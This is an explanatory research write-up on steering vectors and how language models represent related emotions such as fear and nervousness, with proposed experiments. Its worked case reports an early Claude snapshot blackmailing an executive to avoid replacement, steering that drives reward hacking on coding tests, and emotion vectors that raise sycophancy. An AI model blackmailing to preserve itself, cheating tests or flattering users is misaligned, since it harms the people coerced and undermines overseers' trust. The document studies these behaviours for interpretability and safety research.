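The output scores behaved differently. Adding a vector as long as the original steering vector moved Qwen's scores 85% to 105% as far as steering itself had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. Adding a direction that later layers ignore would not have moved them at all. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further still, which Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but replacement removes one vector as well as adding another. If every direction mattered equally, adding a vector would move the scores $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ times as far as replacing one. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, which is consistent with its later layers ignoring no particular direction.

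The experiments support the claim that many vectors have the same effect on a single rated trait. These vectors may differ in their other effects, so rating more concepts narrows the set of candidate vectors.

Other results are harder to interpret. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference-in-means vector with the main direction of variation in the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54 but similar ratings ($d = 0.19$). The similarity would be striking if both vectors clearly changed the sentiment, but the ratings would also be similar if neither vector changed it much.

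The paper estimates how many directions the models ignore by counting those in which activations varied over 200 prompts, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't reveal more than 199 such directions. Guo and colleagues also proved that later layers may respond to directions in which ordinary activations never vary. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown that the directions the models ignore are the same as those in which activations don't vary.

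### Which claims of distinctness survive

A difference in effects survives the argument. Let $u$ and $v$ be the "afraid" and "angry" vectors, and add any ignored directions $u_0$ and $v_0$ to them:

$$J(u + u_0) - J(v + v_0) = Ju - Jv$$

If $u$ and $v$ have different effects, then so do any vectors $u'$ and $v'$ that produce the same outputs as $u$ and $v$ respectively. A researcher can therefore conclude that pushing towards fear differs from pushing towards anger without knowing which vectors are the model's own. The difference must remain after adjusting the strengths, since even $v$ and $2v$, which differ only in strength, have different effects. It must also appear in the ratings for fear and anger, because adding a random vector changes the output too.

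Cosines between steering vectors can't support claims about the model, because components in directions the model ignores can change a cosine to almost any value. The cosine between the vectors' effects, $Ju$ and $Jv$, doesn't have this problem, and researchers can compute it from the model's gradients. For a difference-in-means vector, there is additional evidence because the vector comes from activations on real texts rather than from a search for certain outputs. However, this evidence is about what the activations contain and doesn't establish that the model uses it.

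### Edits outside the normal range

A difference in effects may also appear only in states that the model never reaches without steering. The simplest check is to record the "afraid" score on many ordinary and frightening texts, and to steer no further than the highest score recorded. Adding the same vector to every text can exceed this limit on texts that are already frightening, so setting the score to a value from a real text is safer.

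Each score can be normal while their combination is not. Suppose fear and unpleasantness both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a combination $x$ is, given the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Raising both scores to 2 gives a distance of 2.1. Raising fear to 2 and leaving unpleasantness at 0 gives 4.6, although neither score is extreme. Selective steering is meant to produce this kind of combination, so the more closely two concepts are linked in ordinary text, the less natural a selective edit becomes. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that keeping an SAE's reconstruction error in the activation doesn't prevent this problem.

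The researcher can look for real texts with the unusual combination of emotions, such as a story about an enjoyable fright on a roller coaster, and check whether the model treats them like the steered ones. If the selective effect appears only at distances greater than any real text reaches, it shows what the edit can do but not how the model normally separates the emotions.

### What to replicate

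Repeating the experiment on another layer is the least demanding replication. The residual stream carries a vector added at layer 15 on to layer 16, so the same result in ten neighbouring layers is not ten independent confirmations. Early layers can also repeat a result because an "afraid" latent there detects only the word, not the concept. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined 3.9 million latents in six models and found that those responding to a single token are concentrated in early layers.

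New prompts are a stricter test if they use new templates. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) treats robustness as a separate stage after the causal tests. This stage covers paraphrases, new kinds of text, adversarial wording and further training of the model.

Researchers using SAEs should also repeat the training with a different random seed, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only 30% of latents in one large SAE recurred when the seed changed. They also need a baseline for the agreement between runs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses the agreement between random sets of directions.

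A latent that turns up in repeated searches may still lack robust causal effects. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 for latents involved in translation across many languages. Twenty-two latents passed a strict test for discovery, but only one had robust causal effects. Researchers therefore have to repeat the intervention as well as the search.

Researchers can't directly compare vectors from two models, because the models' activations have different axes and often different lengths. They can instead compare the steering matrices, after scaling each row to the same main effect. If steering with the "afraid" vector raises anger by 0.1 of the vector's main effect in one model and by 0.6 in another, both results may be correct.

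## Related emotions: a full worked case

Emotions are a hard case for these tests because so many of them are similar. In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues made vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words include "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", and it would be surprising if the model had a separate feature for each. At the other extreme, it might represent only how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, so that every emotion vector is a mixture of those two. The study has enough data to narrow down where the model falls between these extremes.

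For each of 171 emotions, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. This produced 205,200 stories. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, took the mean for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. This subtraction removes what the emotions have in common. It also forces the average cosine between them below zero, but only slightly because there are so many emotions. The researchers then removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral dialogues. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

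The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the topics cancel. But the researchers didn't vary the emotions independently of each other. In one of the published "afraid" stories, a scientist loses sleep over a video call with a rival and can't click to accept the invitation. The same story would work just as well for "nervous". If many "afraid" stories are like this, the "afraid" vector will contain some of "nervous" regardless of how the model represents the two emotions.

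Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results don't show whether the model feels anything. The studies of other models, which also measure only activations and behaviour, don't show this either.

### Implicit scenarios and changed numbers

The first check used 12 messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. In the one for "nervous", the user has a job interview the next day. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the vectors at the colon just before the model's reply, and they generally matched their intended scenarios. But with only one message per emotion, a vector for job interviews could give the same result as a vector for nervousness.

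All 12 messages also activated the "loving" vector, even the one about the break-in, probably because the model was about to write a caring reply. A vector's value at the colon therefore depends on the reply as well as on the user's emotion. In a test with eight other messages, the values during the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message.

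The second check changed only a number in a fixed sentence. As the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking rose to life-threatening levels, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell. In a related test, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. Early layers showed no clear difference at the number, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. A detector of frightening words couldn't produce this result, because the other words are identical and the user sounds cheerful.

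But a higher dose also makes the situation more unpleasant and more intense, so a single signal for bad situations would also raise "afraid" and lower "calm". To separate fear from anger, the researcher needs a second sentence in which the number affects anger but not danger, such as how many times a neighbour has ignored the same request. The "afraid" vector should then respond to the dose but not to the number of ignored requests, and the "angry" vector should respond to the ignored requests but not to the dose.

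A third check comes closer to a steering matrix. The researchers steered the model while it completed "He feels", at a strength of 0.5 relative to the average norm of the residual stream. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the words for other emotions less likely. This result may overstate how selective the vectors are, because the words compete for a single position. When "afraid" becomes more likely, "nervous" can become less likely even if the model would describe the man as equally nervous in a longer text.

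Passing each vector through the output matrix also shows which tokens it directly promotes. The "afraid" vector most strongly promotes tokens such as "panic" and "terror", while the "nervous" vector promotes "nervous" and "anxiety". Both promote "trem", presumably from "tremble".

The tokens that activate a vector most can also be a misleading guide to what it represents. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. At least 52% of the vectors had their highest activation on a structural token with no conceptual content. Even in documents that contained the vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time, so the vectors are not simple keyword detectors.

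### What remains beyond valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their *arousal*, or intensity, as well as their valence. To look for these dimensions, Sofroniew and colleagues computed *principal components*, the directions along which the 171 vectors vary most. They compared the emotions' positions on the first two components with human ratings, which were available for 45 emotions. Hollowell did the same in Gemma, with newly written stories.

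| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first component | 26% | 26.7% |
| Variance along the second component | 15% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

In Claude, the first two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Averaging over 1,200 stories removes most of the random noise, so the remainder probably contains something systematic, but that could be the writer's habits. Two of the five published "nervous" stories and one of the five "guilty" stories have a character wiping their palms on their jeans, and someone's jaw goes slack in two of the five "surprised" stories. Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so the agreement between the two models doesn't rule this out.

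The two components also only partly match valence and arousal. The first has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, which means they share about 66% of their variance. The second has a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, which means they share about 44%. With only 45 emotions, the 95% confidence interval for the arousal correlation runs from about 0.45 to 0.80. Removing the two components would therefore leave some valence and arousal in the vectors and take out some of the other differences between the emotions.

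Fear and anger provide better evidence that emotion vectors represent more than valence and arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate 27 emotion labels from −1 to 1. Anger received −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, fear received −0.70 and 0.80, and nervousness received −0.50 and 0.75. Fear was therefore closer to anger than to nervousness. If Claude placed the emotions similarly and represented only valence and arousal, its "afraid" vector should resemble "angry" more than "nervous". But Sofroniew and colleagues found that fear clusters with anxiety, and anger with hostility and frustration.

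That evidence has two weaknesses. In Gemma, about a third of the emotions changed groups when Hollowell repeated the clustering with a different random start. Much of the geometry was already present in the model's static token embeddings. These embeddings grouped emotions into similar families, and their main axis correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of valence. The distinction between fear and anger could therefore come largely from vocabulary, as Barenholtz's results with static embeddings also suggest.

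Arousal was the exception. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31 of 46, so the model's layers contribute much more to it. Hollowell still doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the correlation held only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included. The overall geometry changed sharply between layers 22 and 26 and was almost constant from layer 27 to 34.

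Sun and colleagues also found arousal harder to locate. They made 27 emotion vectors from a collection of 211,225 labelled texts, using only texts with a single label, and subtracted the mean for neutral texts. They then fitted combinations of the vectors' principal components to predict the model's own ratings of valence and arousal. In Llama, the correlations for the labels used in the fit were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. When they projected 44,728 English words onto the resulting axes, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They point out that a word's arousal depends more on context than its valence does.

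Fitting the axes to human ratings instead gave similar directions for valence, with cosines above 0.90 in every layer of the three models tested. For arousal, they guarantee only cosines above 0.65. If two arousal axes have a cosine of 0.65, removing one leaves

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.65^2} = 0.76$$

of the other's length. A researcher who removes "arousal" and still finds a similarity between two emotions may therefore be looking at the arousal that the first axis missed.

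Steering with arousal changed the intensity of Llama's text, as intended, and hardly affected its valence. Steering with valence also worked as intended, but it raised arousal too. Steering towards positive valence changed valence by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale and raised arousal by 0.49, while steering towards negative valence changed valence by about 0.73 and raised arousal by 0.22. Human readers also tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more intense. An "afraid" vector can therefore raise the ratings of other intense emotions merely by making a text more unpleasant.

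### Behavioural profiles

A behavioural test can distinguish emotions of the same valence only if its result depends on something besides valence. The result of the preference test in Sofroniew and colleagues' study depends mostly on valence. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. A model with only a feature for pleasantness could produce both results.

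The blackmail test is more informative. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In one version of the scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The table shows the blackmail rates at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
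| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

These rates don't describe the model that Anthropic released, which rarely blackmails in this test.

Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate. If only valence mattered, they should have had opposite effects, so this result is evidence against valence alone. It still needs a random-vector control, because any push on the activations might lower the rate by disrupting a multi-step plan. Disruption is less likely to explain the effects of "desperate", which raised the rate when added and lowered it when subtracted.

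Valence and arousal together could still explain most of the pattern. Suppose the tendency to blackmail changes with arousal minus 0.6 times valence. The positions in this table are invented.

| Steering | Valence | Arousal | Predicted change | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "desperate" | −0.7 | 0.8 | +1.22 | Rise |
| Add "calm" | 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.16 | Fall |
| Add "happy" | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.24 | Fall |
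| Add "sad" | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.12 | Fall |
| Subtract "nervous" | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.05 | Rise |

The rule predicts the first four results correctly, so they don't require a specific feature for desperation. "Happy" lowers the rate because it is pleasant, and "sad" lowers it because it is low in arousal. But the prediction for "happy" depends on its position. With Llama's ratings for joy (valence 0.90, arousal 0.87) and sadness (valence −0.80, arousal −0.60), no weight on valence works for both, since joy requires a weight above 0.97 and sadness one below 0.75. The researcher should therefore use the positions of the actual vectors instead of plausible guesses.

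"Nervous" doesn't fit the rule. Subtracting it should have made the model calmer and less likely to blackmail, but the blackmail rate rose. The model's reasoning in these runs was confident and showed few moral reservations. Perhaps nervousness includes hesitation, which neither valence nor arousal captures. This result is the best evidence in the blackmail test for something beyond the two axes, but it comes from one kind of scenario.

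With "angry", the blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell. The model was still harmful at a strength of 0.1, where it told the whole company about the affair, but this didn't count as blackmail because it gave up the model's leverage. Subtracting "calm" at the same strength often had the same result. A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate at high strength might conclude that anger and desperation have opposite effects. Recording threats and public disclosure separately would be better, because the choice between them could distinguish an angry reaction from a desperate one.

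"Desperate" and "calm" look like opposite ends of a single feature. The five tokens that "calm" lowers most include "desperate" and "desper", and the two vectors have nearly mirrored effects on blackmail and on reward hacking, where a model passes tests by cheating. On seven impossible coding tasks, raising the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. The same change in "calm" lowered it from about 65% to 10%.

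Their effects on the text were less alike. In one task, adding "desperate" made the model cheat without visible emotion, while subtracting "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts. This suggests that the vectors differ in more than sign, but outbursts become more common as steering gets stronger, and the same strength may have a larger effect with one vector than with the other. To test this, one could compare the two at strengths that produce the same rate of cheating and have readers rate how agitated the text sounds.

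The same axis may affect sycophancy differently in different models and tests. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic towards users with implausible beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher. "Calm" is low in arousal, but Sun and colleagues found that lowering arousal made Llama agree less often with a user's opinion on multiple-choice political questions. Agreement fell from 78% to 61%, and raising arousal increased it to 84%. Both results may be right, because the tests differ so much.

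Their results on refusal suggest that some effects of an emotion vector may not come from the emotion itself. Llama refused 86.5% of harmful requests without steering. Adding its vector for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy or sadness at a strength of 0.1 raised this to between 90.5% and 93.5%. But steering along the arousal axis lowered refusal, so the joy and excitement vectors should have lowered it too if they represented only positive valence and high arousal. One explanation is that all six vectors contain the difference between emotional and neutral texts, because the researchers subtracted the neutral mean. The axes exclude this difference because they come from vectors centred on the average emotion.

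The effect of the arousal axis may not be emotional either. Sun and colleagues picked 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying, such as the "I" of "I can't", and fixed their scores at the values from the start of the reply. Without any steering, this reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26%, while fixing 21 random tokens had no effect. They propose that arousal steering works partly by making such words more or less likely. Steering with nine random vectors left the refusal rate within 2 or 3 percentage points of normal, so steering of the same size in an arbitrary direction wasn't enough. At a strength of 0.45, though, 29% to 71% of the responses under arousal steering were abnormal, so the results at more moderate strengths are better evidence.

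### Present speaker, other speaker and hidden emotion

In a conversation, it also matters which speaker is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a user and an AI assistant and chose the two speakers' emotions independently, so an excited user might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they made separate vectors for the speaker whose turn it is and for the other speaker.

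The two sets of vectors were nearly at right angles, so "afraid" for the present speaker and "afraid" for the other speaker are almost unrelated directions, although both concern fear. The emotions had nearly the same pattern of similarities within each set, which suggests that neither set was mostly noise. The result also held when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model seems to distinguish the present speaker from the other one rather than humans from AI.

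The original story vectors were closer to the vectors for the present speaker than to those for the other speaker. When the researchers compared the story and present-speaker vectors on the messages with implicit emotions, one set explained 66% of the variance in the other on average. This is good evidence of convergent validity, because the vectors come from different kinds of text. If the researchers had compared the story vectors only with those for the other speaker, they would have found low cosines and might have concluded that the story vectors don't represent emotions.

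Speaker roles can also make two emotions look distinct when they aren't. Suppose a researcher makes an "afraid" vector from the present speaker's turns and an "angry" vector from the turns in which the other speaker is angry. The cosine between them would be close to zero because of the roles alone. To compare fear and anger, the researcher must take both vectors from the same role. The vectors for the other speaker also seem to contain some of the present speaker's likely reaction, so "angry" in that role might include fear of the angry person.

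The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that a character has without expressing it. They wrote dialogues in which an introduction describes how a character feels, and the character then expresses the emotion, hides it, or talks about something else. A probe trained to pick the right emotion out of 15 was correct 71% to 83% of the time in four of the five kinds of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. In the fifth kind, where the character discussed a neutral topic, it was correct 39% of the time.

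These scores came from a held-out tenth of the data. On ordinary documents, the probe's values were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues think the probe may have learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. It could, for example, have picked up traces of the introduction's wording, which would help just as much on the held-out dialogues. The failure doesn't show that the model lacks a lasting representation of emotion. That representation might be non-linear, or the model might retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

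### Cross-effects to expect among related emotions

Even good emotion vectors will probably also affect similar emotions. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate them after each sentence for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They used these ratings to make a two-dimensional map, in which passages with similar ratings are close together, and located each emotion at the average position of the passages rated highest for it. The distances between the six emotions correlated at 0.93 with distances based on human ratings of valence and arousal.

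They then steered the model with each emotion and asked for the ratings again. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. In general, the closer two emotions were on the map, the more steering with one raised the ratings for the other, with a correlation of 0.65. The emotions formed two broad groups on the map, one with happiness and surprise and one with the remaining four. On average, steering with an emotion raised the ratings only for others in its group.

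A correlation of 0.65 means that distance accounts for about 42% of the variation in the effects. That figure may be too high, because the study may have included pairs that match each emotion with itself. These pairs would strengthen the correlation, since an emotion's distance to itself is zero and its effect on itself is usually the largest. Six emotions make 36 ordered pairs with these included and 30 without. For story genres, the study reports a correlation of 0.42 with a p-value of 0.01, which fits 36 pairs better than 30 if the test was two-sided. The researchers could settle this by recalculating the emotion correlation with only the 30 pairs of different emotions.

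The distances also come from the model's ratings, not from the steering vectors. If Llama tends to give the same stories high ratings for both sadness and anger, the two emotions will be close on the map, and a steered Llama may still give them similar ratings for the same reason. Because the steered model also produces the ratings, the result doesn't show that text written under steering would be angrier.

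The results also depended on how the researchers made the vectors. Difference-in-means vectors had smaller cross-effects than probe directions, but also a smaller maximum effect on the intended emotion. Adding a probe direction at one layer had no lasting effect, because later layers corrected for it. Probe directions worked only when added across seven layers.

These results make it easier to judge a cross-effect between related emotions. A researcher can plot the cross-effects of many pairs against the distance within each pair and see whether a particular pair lies above the trend. If "afraid" raises nervousness no more than the distance predicts, the cross-effect isn't evidence of a special link between them. It can still be too large for someone who wants to change one without the other, so the largest acceptable cross-effect should depend on the use, not on the trend.

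### Testing "afraid" against "nervous"

The behavioural profiles and the geometry don't show whether near-synonyms share one feature. "Afraid" and "nervous" are a better test of this than "desperate" and "sad", which are too far apart in arousal to settle it. Both "afraid" and "nervous" are unpleasant and intense, but one can define fear as a response to present danger and nervousness as a response to an uncertain future event.

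An invented example shows why the choice of pair matters. Suppose each emotion's vector is the sum of four perpendicular parts, one each for valence, arousal, threat, and something specific to that emotion.

| Vector | Valence | Arousal | Threat | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Afraid" | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Nervous" | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Angry" | −3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Removing valence and arousal lowers the cosine between "afraid" and "angry" from 0.75 to 0. It lowers the cosine between "afraid" and "nervous" only from 0.92 to 0.80, because both still contain threat. We therefore can't infer much about fear and nervousness from a finding that fear and anger differ beyond valence and arousal.

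The experiment could go as follows:

1. Write scenes in four versions, with fear, nervousness, both or neither. A climber's rope might slip, or she might hang safely and think about tomorrow's competition. Use at least two writers, and have readers rate every scene for both emotions, valence and arousal. Match the fear-only and nervous-only scenes for valence and arousal.
2. Estimate the valence and arousal directions from other emotions, leaving out "afraid", "nervous" and their near-synonyms. Remove both directions from the two vectors.
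3. Compare what is left, correcting for noise. Do the same for "afraid" and "scared", which show how similar two vectors for practically the same emotion are.
4. Steer with what is left of each vector, at strengths that have an equal effect on its own emotion, and have readers rate the texts. As a control, steer with random vectors of the same length from which the same two directions have been removed.

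For the second step, let $v_i$ be the vector for emotion $i$, and let $V_i$ and $A_i$ be its human ratings for valence and arousal, minus their averages. The directions to remove are

$$b_V = \sum_i V_i\, v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_A = \sum_i A_i\, v_i$$

Removing the whole plane spanned by $b_V$ and $b_A$ at once, as when ablating two overlapping features, gives the edited vector $v' = v - QQ^\top v$, where the columns of $Q$ are now an orthonormal basis for that plane. The valence-weighted sum of the edited vectors is $b_V - QQ^\top b_V = 0$, and the arousal-weighted sum is zero for the same reason. So across the emotions used, no entry of the edited vectors correlates linearly with either rating. Removing the first two principal components does not guarantee this.

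The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What is left of the two vectors | Steering with what is left of "afraid" |
|---|---|---|
| Only valence and arousal | Noise and habits of one writer, which don't recur with another | Fear and nervousness stay the same |
| One feature for threat | As similar as "afraid" and "scared" | Both rise, in the same proportion as with "nervous" |
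| Two concepts with a common part | Less similar than "afraid" and "scared" | Fear rises more than nervousness, and the reverse with "nervous" |

A behavioural test could use the same climber. If she is afraid, the story should continue with her securing herself or calling for help. If she is nervous, she might go over the competition route again. Ablating what is left of "afraid" should then mainly impair the model's predictions in the first case, and ablating what is left of "nervous" should mainly impair them in the second. If either ablation impairs predictions equally in both cases, the model may be relying on threat in general, even if readers could tell the steered texts apart.

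Readers should also rate the steered texts for valence and arousal. If the arousal ratings still rise, the second step probably missed part of the arousal axis, which can happen because different estimates of that axis agree poorly. The researcher would then have to estimate the axis again from other texts, or compare fear and nervousness only in steered texts with equal arousal.
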